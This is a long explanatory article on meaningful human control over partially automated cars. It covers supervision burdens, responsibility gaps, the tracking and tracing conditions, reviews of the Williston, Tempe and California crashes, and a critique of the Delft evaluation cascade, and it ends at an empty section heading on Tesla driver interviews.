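# Meaningful human control in partially automated driving: what drivers need to know to supervise the car

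## What the driver does in a partly automated car, and what meaningful human control requires

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and intervenes when the system errs. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (none) to 5 (automation that can drive anywhere a person could). Partial automation is Level 2, as are most systems on sale today (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). The software does most of the moment-to-moment work, but the driver remains legally responsible for the outcome, even when the trouble starts with a software error.

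Meaningful human control is a philosophical standard for judging whether people have the kind of control over an automated system that makes it fair to hold them responsible for what the system does. Philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, adopted it from the debate on autonomous weapons and apply it to arrangements such as partly automated driving.

### One motorway trip

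A commuter drives onto the motorway, settles into a lane and switches the system on. The car's sensors then find the lane markings and the vehicle in front, and the software steers to stay between the markings and adjusts the speed to keep a gap. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers. The operational layer is steering, braking and accelerating from second to second, the tactical layer is manoeuvres such as merging and overtaking, and the strategic layer is planning the destination and route. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic Level 2 system as taking over the operational layer and leaving the other two to the driver. Some newer products also change lanes and take exits, but they are still Level 2 because the driver has to supervise.

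Unlike manual driving, partly automated driving requires the driver to supervise a system. The driver must watch both the road and the system, judge whether the system is handling the situation, and intervene when it isn't. Suppose the road narrows for repairs, and workers have painted yellow lines over the old white ones. The car follows the white lines towards a barrier and gives no warning, because its software hasn't detected a problem. An error without a warning is called a silent failure. The driver can catch this one only by watching the road and comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

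A Level 3 system would change the driver's duty on the same road. It performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic it was designed for. The driver may stop watching but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers about 67 metres in 2 seconds and nearly 870 metres in 26. The range comes from an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton on non-urgent handovers, so drivers had little reason to hurry. In an emergency they would presumably react faster, though perhaps not better. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 does not obviously make the driver's job easier. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report an inventory of driving tasks in which the mismatch between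 what the automation requires of people and what people can do was worst around Level 3. At Level 2 the driver may get no request at all, and has to notice the problem as well as solve it.

### Why supervising is harder than it sounds

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hard part. The operator then practises less and loses skill, but still has to step in when something abnormal happens, which takes more skill than usual. The operator also has to check a machine that was installed because it does the routine work better than a person. A motorway driver is in much the same position. After months of letting the car steer, she has to take the wheel at speed, next to a barrier, at the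 most difficult moment of the trip.

Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed markedly more jumps after the first half hour. Drivers who go from active control to passive monitoring risk the same decline. George and colleagues describe a state of mental underload in which vigilance drops and reactions slow. A system that works well makes this worse, because every uneventful hour gives the driver another reason to rely on it. Ship's officers who use automatic positioning systems told researchers that their work was "99% boredom and 1% panic", a remark Calvert and colleagues quote from the maritime literature.

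Automation may weaken a driver's motivation as well as her attention. Psychologists call the feeling of having started and controlled an action oneself the "sense of agency". George and colleagues cite experiments in which this feeling weakened as automation increased, and others in which people who felt they had not caused an action were less ready to accept moral responsibility for its result. If these findings hold on the motorway, the driver has less reason to supervise the car and is also less able to.

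Training is the obvious remedy, but some driving examiners, who would have to test its results, have doubts. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues report, eleven Dutch examiners complained that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that buyers understand the assistance functions in their cars. Some questioned whether anyone can learn to monitor such a system at all, and the group urged that monitoring should not become a key task of driving. The opinions of eleven people are thin evidence, though examiners have professional experience in judging whether people can drive.

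### Understanding, control and responsibility

In manual driving, the driver usually understands what the car will do when she turns the wheel, has enough control to make it do something else, and is responsible for the result. Automation can separate understanding from control and responsibility. The manufacturer's engineers understand the lane-keeping software far better than any customer does, but they are not in the car. The driver can turn the wheel and is still responsible under traffic law, but she may not know that the software misreads repainted lines.

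The Boeing 737 Max crashes show what can happen when operators lack only an understanding of the automation. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new automatic control system acted on faulty sensor data. The pilots were at the controls and responsible for the flights, but according to Calvert and colleagues, they did not know the system was on board and did not manage to intervene.

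The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the position of a person who is still responsible for a system but no longer controls it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and so shield everyone who built the system.

Philosophers have mostly worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody takes the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience would become impossible to predict. Since responsibility requires knowledge and control, he concluded that society must give up either such machines or the practice of holding someone responsible for what they do. He called this problem a responsibility gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that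 systems that don't learn can also produce gaps, and that "responsibility" covers at least four different things, each of which can be missing without the others.

The first is culpability, or blameworthiness for a wrong. They give the example of a car with a driver, an assistance system, a manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning firm, data from many other drivers, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. After an avoidable crash, everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse, because no one could have foreseen or prevented it alone.

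Moral accountability is milder: it is the ordinary duty to explain your actions when someone asks. If a car brakes hard on an empty stretch of road and is hit from behind, its driver owes the other driver an explanation but may not have one. Public accountability is the corresponding duty of officials to citizens. It fails when, for example, a road authority allows a car on the road without being able to inspect its proprietary software, and then cannot explain that decision after a death.

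Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. People can fall short of it because they do not realise the duty is theirs, or because they do realise it but lack the ability or the will to carry it out. A driver who knows she must watch the road, but whose attention drifts after half an hour, falls into the second group. Gaps in active responsibility matter most for supervision because they arise while there is still time to avoid a crash.

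Not everyone accepts that responsibility gaps are a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society rightly accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that standards of reasonable care are settled for bridges, but people still disagree about the right standards for automated systems. That seems right, though the danger in a Level 2 car is a little different from the one Matthias had in mind. The driver is already legally responsible, so an unfair verdict is at least as likely as no verdict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against both errors, which they call scapegoating and impunity.

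*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Whether or not the new terms are better, the distinction is useful for partial automation because missing knowledge and missing control need different remedies. A good explanation can warn a driver that the car is about to follow the wrong line, but it can't give the driver more room to steer away from the barrier.

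### Meaningful human control: from weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the diplomatic debate on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued, roughly, that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but nobody had defined it in terms that an engineer could implement or a lawmaker could enforce. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

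They start by observing that a human "in the loop" may control very little. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but has neither the information nor the options to influence it. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do. They wrote this with soldiers in mind, but it applies equally to a drowsy commuter in a partly automated car.

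For a better notion of control, they turned to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. On this view, a responsible person needs "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to her action must respond to reasons. If she had a strong reason to do otherwise, the process would, in a fair range of situations, lead her to recognize that reason and act on it. An agoraphobic man does not meet this condition if he sees someone in the street who needs help and knows he ought to go, but cannot leave the house. Second, the process must be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the result.

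Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process by which a person acts to include machines. When a driver uses lane-keeping software to get to work, the software is part of that process. Responsiveness to reasons, which they rename tracking, is then required of the driver, car, road and traffic rules together. Ownership of the process is renamed tracing.

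### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use to say what "responds" means. Let P stand for "a lorry is blocking the lane". A car tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, the car would register a blocked lane;
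- if P were false, the car would not register one.

Both conditionals concern what the car would do, so a clean record on the roads driven so far does not establish either. The car may have responded correctly while relying on the wrong cues. A standard example is an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies but in fact relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fatal 2016 crash in which, as they describe it, the automation classified a large white truck as part of the sky. That car had presumably handled many trucks correctly before. They add that no real system will satisfy the conditionals in every imaginable case, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

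As well as registering the facts, the car must change its behaviour as people's reasons change. If a family is standing on the hard shoulder beside a broken-down car, a considerate driver slows and moves over. Software that responds only to lane markings and the gap ahead keeps its speed and its line. Although it has made no error by its own measures, it has failed to track a reason that almost anyone would recognise.

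This does not settle the matter at Level 2, because tracking applies to the driver and the car together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that the human part of the system may do the responding. If the driver sees the family and steers away, the driver and car together have tracked the reason to avoid them. A Level 2 car can therefore have large blind spots and still meet the tracking condition, provided the driver compensates for them every time. That depends heavily on supervision, which people find very hard.

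The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, and for cars they are not only the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not necessarily an individual driver's interpretation of them. Designers can also help a car meet the condition by changing its surroundings. For example, a car that handles cyclists badly may still meet it on a road closed to cyclists. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for manufacturers and regulators by Calvert, Johnsen and George, gives the example of a model whose sensors work poorly in low light. Its makers can write "sufficient daylight only" into the operational design domain, and lawmakers can forbid drivers to use it outside that domain. Manufacturers and lawmakers can thus make the car's behaviour reflect the human reason "do not hurt anyone"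 before anyone gets in.

A system can pass the test for meaningful human control without being good. If a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are wicked. Meaningful human control is meant only to make it possible to hold her responsible.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises a different objection, that tracking is defined in terms of particular agents' reasons. This is hard to reconcile with moral theories that treat reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that they count equally for everybody. The objection has philosophical force, but it makes little difference to most of what goes wrong in a Level 2 car, where the driver, manufacturer and lawmaker all have the same reason to avoid the barrier.

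### Tracing

Drunk driving illustrates the idea behind tracing. At the moment of the crash, the driver is in no state to act responsibly, but her responsibility traces back to when she started drinking, knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving many people and machines. A system satisfies the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it is in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

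Tracing requires the same person to meet both requirements at once. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes how the requirements can be split between two parties in cars that switch between manual and automated driving. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software, and perhaps also the mental limits of the people who will use it, but shifts the responsibility to customers by having them accept terms and conditions. The customer knows that she is responsible, but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to retake control. Each meets only one of the requirements, so tracing is not satisfied.

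Taken literally, the tracing condition could let a manufacturer off too easily, because one well-informed engineer who accepts responsibility would satisfy it, however little the driver understands. That might be enough for assigning blame, but it will not prevent many crashes at Level 2, where only the driver can act in the next three seconds. The driver's understanding therefore has to be adequate whatever the engineer knows. Researchers at Delft later included this requirement by saying that a system must match the capacities of the people who have to control it. They also treated tracing as a matter of degree, and engineers have since devised a scoring table for it.

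Van den Hoven had earlier used the case of airline pilots to derive a further duty that is also relevant to drivers. Before starting the cockpit routine, a pilot should check whether the aircraft's systems will allow her to do what she ought to do, or have someone check for her. If she skips the check and the system then stops her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to that omission. Since the check has to be possible, designers and manufacturers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult, and a buyer who cannot find out when her car loses track of the lane has a complaint against them.

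### A hand on the wheel

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think control requires more than a car that responds to the driver at one of Michon's three layers (her plans, her manoeuvres or her steering). If that were enough, someone who typed in a destination would be in control even if she neither understood nor wanted most of what the car did on the way. They instead order the reasons behind a car's behaviour by how closely they bear on it, and call this the proximity scale. They took the idea from philosophers of action, who distinguish an intention to do something now from the longer plan it serves.

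When the car passes a lorry, the reason closest to the car's movement is the driver's intention to correct the steering by a few degrees because the lorry is drifting. Her decision to overtake is a little further away on the scale, and her plan to be at work by nine is further still. The reasons of people outside the car are more distant. They include the designers' choice of how much room to leave beside large vehicles and, near the far end, a lawmaker's aim to reduce road deaths. Distance on the scale depends partly on time and place and partly on scope, since an aim like the lawmaker's covers far more than one manoeuvre. All of these people can have some control over the car, provided its behaviour changes with their reasons.

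The scale is most useful after a crash, when it can help identify controllers whom a narrow inquiry misses. In 2018 a test car belonging to Uber, in automated mode with an operator on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to more distant reasons. Uber wanted to develop unfinished technology on public roads, and the Arizona authorities wanted to attract technology companies. The car was on the road because of both aims, so it seems fair to ask Uber and the authorities for an account, and perhaps to blame them in part.

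The driver on the motorway can have a hand on the wheel and still lack meaningful control. She has operational control, in that she can steer the car if she pulls hard enough. But the software is keeping the car on a path that somebody else designed, for reasons she may discover only when the car acts on them. If she discovers them too late to change the outcome, the car has failed to track her reasons when it mattered. If she believed all along that the car could read the yellow lines, she also fails the first requirement of tracing. Her hand on the wheel shows little more than a causal connection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for meaningful control without a hand on the wheel, for instance over a vehicle that runs in a dedicated lane and whose designers know its limits and take responsibility for them.

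### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are still some way from being usable in an engineering specification, but Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have proposed four properties that bring them closer.

The system should have a moral operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions in which the technology works. A moral one also covers where people think it right to use the technology, given who could get hurt and who could still step in. For example, a road past a school at closing time might be outside the moral domain even if the sensors can handle it. When the car leaves the moral domain, control and responsibility should pass to a human in an orderly way.

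The driver and the software should also have shared representations, meaning compatible but not necessarily identical pictures of the situation. The driver does not need the software's map of the road, but she does need to know which line it is following. The software needs to be able to distinguish a deliberate steering movement from a hand resting on the wheel.

People should have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. A driver who may override the car at any time but notices the problem half a second too late has the authority but lacks the ability. Authority would be missing if the driver saw the barrier but had to fight the steering. The fourth property is that the system's actions are linked to those of a human who is aware of being responsible for them.

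George and colleagues turned three of these properties into statements that drivers could rate from 1 to 10, for example whether the automated vehicle had understood their intentions, whether they had enough control, and whether they felt responsible. These ratings measure how much control drivers feel they have, which crash reports cannot show. But a complacent driver may feel very much in control of a car that she misunderstands.

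### What makes an explanation usable

Tracing requires two kinds of understanding, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues call by the philosophical terms "know-that" and "know-how". Know-that is knowledge of facts about the system, such as that it misreads repainted lines. Know-how is practical skill, such as taking the wheel back at 120 km/h without swerving into the next lane. A driver can have either without the other. Explanations supply know-that but do little for know-how, which takes practice that on-screen messages can't replace.

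Computer scientists usually call a system explainable if its user can study and understand how it turns inputs into outputs, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt this basic sense. They argue that explainability of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. It is not sufficient because a complex system's behaviour may be explained only afterwards, slowly and to a few specialists, too late for anyone to predict the behaviour or prevent the harm. Nor is it necessary, since a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads is culpable whether or not anyone can explain what it did. A driver therefore needs a different kind of explanation, because she can supervise the car perfectly well without knowing how a neural network weighs pixels.

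A usable explanation is information that reaches the driver in time, that she can take in while driving, and that improves her decision about whether and how to intervene. It can be quite shallow. "Lane markings unclear ahead", spoken several seconds before the roadworks, would qualify if it got her to look up and take the wheel. The same words in small print on a screen, when the car is already heading for the barrier, would come too late. A faithful display of everything the cameras detect might arrive early enough but still fail because nobody can read it at speed. A warning that appears on every trip, whether or not there are roadworks, will eventually stop affecting what she does.

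Information can also reach a driver at three different times. Before a drive, she has time for detail, such as a manual, a lesson, a talk with the dealer, or a list of conditions that the system cannot handle. Most know-that can come from this stage, and van den Hoven's check belongs here. Such information helps at the wheel only if she remembers it when the situation arises, and she cannot learn from it that the car has misread the road on a given drive.

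During the drive, the car can give the driver information about the current situation through a sound, a word, a symbol or a force in the steering wheel. This information competes with the traffic for her attention. Warnings also depend on the car detecting its own difficulty, so they cannot help with silent failures, which the car does not detect. Continuous information might help, because a driver who can always see which line the car is following has a chance of spotting the mistake herself.

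After the drive there is time to reconstruct fully what happened. The reconstruction can help an investigator decide who deserves blame, a road authority answer to the public, and a manufacturer find what to repair. It comes too late to help the driver on that trip, but it can add to what she knows before the next one, unless a software update has changed the car's behaviour in the meantime.

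## Scoring real crashes for human control

After a serious crash, investigators can often establish what the car detected, what it did and whether the driver reacted, so the tracking and tracing conditions can be tested against known facts. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied both conditions to three crashes that had made the news. In each case, they found that the manufacturer relied on a person to step in when the automation failed, and that person was poorly placed to do it.

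Two of the cars were Teslas running Autopilot, Tesla's combined steering and speed control. One drove into the side of a lorry's trailer in Florida in May 2016, killing the Tesla driver. The other hit a parked police car in California in May 2018, and the Tesla driver had minor injuries. The third car was the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Calvert and colleagues had official reports on the Florida and Arizona crashes, but only police statements in the press for the California crash. For that crash, they list the driver's state, the driver's actions and the system's performance as unknown.

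They treat these three crashes as representative of partly automated cars in general, but three crashes can show only that a certain kind of failure occurs, not how often. By one estimate they cite, automated cars have an accident every 42,017 miles, and the vast majority of these happen below 10 mph with little or no damage. The Uber was also a prototype with a test operator on board, not a car that anyone could buy.

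### The crash near Williston, Florida

The Florida crash is the best documented of the three. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). On a clear, dry afternoon, a Tesla Model S was travelling on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway, at 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path towards a side road. The car ran under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and continued for another 277 metres, through two wire fences and into a utility pole.

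The automation did not respond to the lorry. Autopilot kept to the speed the driver had set about two minutes earlier, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking came on. Investigators found no fault in the steering, brakes or other major mechanical systems. According to New Equipment Digest, the NTSB concluded that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and could not do so. Calvert and colleagues are less clear. They write in one place that an impaired sensor seems to have caused problems, and in another that the system was working as designed. The difference matters because an impaired sensor would be a fault in one car, whereas a design limit would affect every car of that type at every such junction, and its engineers could have known about it.

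The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Another passage restricted it to roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps. US-27A is called a highway, but local roads cross it, so a driver could have read the first passage as allowing Autosteer there and the second as prohibiting it. The car's software gave the driver no reason to choose the stricter reading. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because a median divides the carriageways, and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph.

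The car gauged his attention from the force of his hands on the wheel. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes before displaying "Hold Steering Wheel", and the wait was longer when it was following another vehicle. At 74 mph, a car covers about 2 kilometres in one minute and 10 in five. If the driver ignored the message, the car sounded a chime, then a louder one, then displayed a final message, and eventually stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. He could restart the sequence as often as he liked by touching the wheel. The alerts were all about his hands, and none warned him that the car could not recognise a lorry crossing the road, which he needed to know at that junction.

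He probably had several seconds to react. A witness driving behind the lorry saw the Tesla come over a rise before the lorry began to turn, and thought the car would have to slow down. Nothing blocked the view, and the sun was behind the Tesla. Investigators photographed the junction from about 750 feet (230 metres) back along the car's route, a distance the car would cover in about seven seconds at 74 mph. That is plenty of time for a driver who is already watching the road, but it leaves much less margin for one who first has to notice that something is wrong.

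The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. This second finding matters for the crash review because it makes the driver's inattention partly a product of the system he was supposed to supervise.

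### How the review reached its verdict

The Uber operator had less time and less help. As Calvert and colleagues summarise the official report, the car's system detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision, but determined that the car needed to brake only 1.3 seconds before it. Emergency braking was disabled while the system was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator, so the operator got no warning even in the nearly five seconds between those two points. The operator, who was distracted, reacted less than a second before the collision. Elsewhere, the review says that the software classified the pedestrian as an anomaly and ignored her, which would be a different failure. If the software ignored her, it needed better classification. If it determined that the car should brake but could not apply the brakes, even a simple alarm might have helped, though 1.3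 seconds is very little time.

Calvert and colleagues first ask who was physically moving each car. In all three cases it was the automation. By this measure there is no gap in control, because either the software or the driver is always steering, even when the software hands control back to a driver who isn't ready. They find a gap only when they apply tracking and tracing.

Calvert and colleagues argue that the car and driver together failed at tracking in each crash. Everyone has a reason to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits a pedestrian, a trailer or a police car. None of the cars responded adequately to that reason, and nobody on board made up for it in time. The evidence for this failure is uneven. Tracking concerns what a system would do across a range of situations, and a single crash is only one of them. The finding about crossing trucks at Williston covers the whole range,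 but nobody had established why the Tesla in California hit the police car. Calvert and colleagues mention unclear road markings as a possible cause but stress that this was unconfirmed.

For tracing, they require at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. They think the drivers should have known they could be held responsible, but they doubt that the drivers could judge what the automation would do or how fast they themselves would react. They base this doubt on general research showing how poorly people monitor automation, and they admit that they don't know how well these particular drivers were trained. Their verdict is therefore about typical drivers, and a driver who knew the car unusually well might have met the requirement.

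Manufacturers, by contrast, meet the requirement of understanding, because their warnings show that they know their cars cannot cope with everything. But many companies have used disclaimers to protect themselves, and Calvert and colleagues conclude from this that designers have only a limited sense of their own moral responsibility. This is the weakest step in the review, because a disclaimer may reflect only a company's legal caution, and an engineer there could still feel fully responsible for the people who drive her cars. Calvert and colleagues also suggest that the authorities who approve vehicles might count as responsible parties, especially in Europe, where they play an important legal role.

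They conclude that nobody met both requirements in any of the crashes. They mention drastic remedies that other researchers have proposed, such as always leaving the physical task of driving to the driver, or skipping the levels of automation that need an immediate human response. They concede that a person driving manually might not have avoided these crashes either.

Crashes are limited evidence of whether drivers had meaningful control. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked five experts on meaningful human control about measuring it. The experts warned that a person in full control can still make a mistake that leads to a bad outcome, and that a good outcome doesn't always mean the person had control. Two of them considered the hit rate important, the share of situations requiring intervention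 in which the operator intervenes. Nobody can calculate this rate from crash reports, because they omit drivers who took the wheel in time to prevent a crash.

### The evaluation cascade

The crash review scores each condition yes or no, although tracing is a matter of degree. In other work, the Delft group has tried to measure it more finely. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) divides the car and driver into core components so that an assessor can trace the chain of control through them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues set out the scoring table, which they call an evaluation cascade. It covers only tracing, and nobody seems to have used it on the three crashes.

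The assessor considers everyone involved, such as the driver and the designers, and scores each of them from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

- **A. Operational control:** how far the agent actually operates the vehicle.
- **B. Human involvement:** how far a human is involved in that control.
- **C. Understanding and use:** how well the person understands what the system can do and is able to use it.
- **D. Moral awareness:** how well the person understands her own moral responsibility for the system.

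C and D are the two requirements of tracing. A and B come first because what people understand matters only if something is controlling the vehicle and a human has some part in that control.

To combine the scores, the assessor first takes the highest score that any agent achieved for each aspect. Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify this by saying that if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. The assessor then works down the list, keeping the lowest score so far as a running score. The running score at D is the final result for tracing.

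Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest scores for a new car are A = 5, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 5. The car is steered competently, a driver is at the wheel, and she knows very well that she will have to answer for a crash. But neither she nor anyone at the manufacturer has more than a rough idea of how the system behaves on real roads. The running score starts at 5, falls to 4 at B and 2 at C, and stays at 2 at D because a high score cannot raise it. The final score is 2 out of 5, and reminding the driver of her duties would not improve it. If better instruction raised C to 4, the final score would rise to 4. Raising C to 5 would not increase it further, because B is only 4.

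Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a case with the same running scores as the invented car, involving a car that can drive in either manual or automated mode. Verhagen and colleagues describe the scenario as an inattentive driver who struggles to retake control. The car scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects. Santoni de Sio and colleagues interpret this as low scores for both understanding and moral awareness. They may be right, but we can't tell from the running scores alone, since the invented car has the same ones despite a perfect original score for moral awareness. The difference affects the remedy, because the invented car needs better-informed people, while the reported car, if their interpretation is right, also needs people who accept their responsibility. An assessor should therefore publish the original scores next to the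 running ones.

The experts in the focus group wanted something similar. One objected that combining everything into a final score removes information, and the others agreed that assessors should look at the separate scores. All five also rejected a pass mark. They said the scores are subjective and designers should aim for the highest possible score instead of a minimum. Most still found the cascade valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. Four of the five had published on how to measure meaningful human control, so these opinions come from insiders in a small field.

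A bigger difficulty is finding evidence for C and D. The driver at Williston used Autopilot on a road for which the manual did not intend it, and he did not react to a lorry in plain view. He may have understood the system poorly and believed that the car would brake, or he may have known that it might not and taken the risk. The recorded data fit both explanations, and nobody can ask him. Lucas Suryana found a related limit in driving-simulator experiments at Delft. He reports in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026) that behavioural data can capture parts of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone.

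Understanding is easier to test before a crash. One expert in the focus group suggested asking an operator what the robot would do in a certain situation, then letting the robot do the task and comparing the result with the answer. A driving instructor could do much the same with a Level 2 car on a test track, for example by asking the driver whether the car will stop for a lorry crossing ahead. A driver who gets this wrong should not score 5 for understanding, however confident she is.

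### Two half-qualified people

The cascade's arithmetic also has a problem, though the analysis here is this reference's own, not the Delft group's. Tracing requires one person to have both the understanding and the moral awareness, but the cascade takes the highest score for each separately, so the two scores can come from different people.

Suppose an engineer knows the lane-keeping software thoroughly but thinks crashes are entirely the customer's responsibility. The driver accepts full responsibility but doesn't know what the software can't do. Let A be 5 and B be 4, as before.

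| | Engineer | Driver | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Understanding and use | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D. Moral awareness | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower of the person's two scores | 1 | 1 | – |

By the published rule, the running scores are 5, 4, 4 and 4, so the car gets 4 out of 5 for tracing, even though nobody involved comes close to meeting both requirements. Calvert and colleagues found almost exactly this arrangement in the crashes and called it a gap, though the cascade would give it a good score. The manufacturers understood the car, and the drivers should have known they were responsible.

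Combining each person's scores for C and D before comparing people fixes the problem. The revised method takes the lower of each person's two scores, then the highest of those results, and lets A and B limit it as before. The engineer and the driver each get 1, so the car gets 1. This method can never give a higher score than the published one, because a person's lower score cannot exceed the highest score anyone got on either aspect. The two methods give the same score when the same person has the highest score on both aspects.

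The published rule has some merit. Large companies divide their work, and it may be unrealistic to expect any one employee both to know the software thoroughly and to answer for its effects. If an engineer and a safety manager talk every day and can each stop a release, it may be fair to score the company as a single agent. Santoni de Sio and colleagues allow both institutions and people to be in control. But the engineer and the driver in the example have never met, and the engineer can't warn her on the motorway. An assessor who wants to count several people as one agent should have to show that knowledge passes between them in time to be used.

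Scoring person by person still lets one well-informed, conscientious engineer make up for an ignorant driver. If the engineer scores 5 on both aspects, the car gets 4 again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven originally wrote that designing for tracing means ensuring that the different people along the chain can do their tasks and know their responsibilities. On that view, an assessor should also report the driver's result separately. Her result is 1 in both versions of the example, and it will stay there until somebody tells her what the software can't do.

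### Does a responsibility gap matter?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap worth measuring. Simpson and Müller's comparison with collapsed bridges suggests that society can tolerate some gaps. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates them at all, because he thinks our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle new machines.

The Williston crash gives the sceptics some support, because several people could plausibly be held responsible for it. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the lorry driver for failing to yield. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil claims for damages, but it identified both the car driver's inattention and the design of Autopilot as causes.

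The Delft group replies that culpability is only one of the four kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and colleagues endorse the view that each kind has its own value, so a gap in any of them is a loss. They also endorse criticism of remedies that address only one aspect of the problem, such as giving machines legal personality. At Williston, the driver had a duty to watch the road but stopped doing so, and the car let him. Finding people to blame after the crash did not address that problem. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites the crash review for a similar reason, and suggests that lethally dangerous situations in which no human is clearly in control may be even more worrying than gaps in responsibility.

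The reply works well for the duty to prevent harm but less well for blame. The sceptics seem to be right that the usual practices can assign blame, even if sometimes unfairly. A sceptic could also accept everything in the crash review and say that it describes a badly designed job rather than a responsibility gap. The label matters little, since somebody has to redesign the job either way.

The comparison with bridges also holds only if the builders took reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable changes once a similar bridge has fallen. Tesla changed Autopilot after the Williston crash. In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, also in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*). It would be hard to call that crash unforeseeable.

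## What Tesla drivers know about the system they supervise

Researchers at Delft interviewed 103 users of Tesla's automation between February and June 2022. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how these drivers behaved at the wheel. Two later papers, both with Lucas Suryana as first author, used the same transcripts to assess tracking (whether the car responds to people's reasons) and tracing (whether somebody both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it). The interviews cover what drivers do and feel much more fully than what they know.

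### The drivers and the interviews

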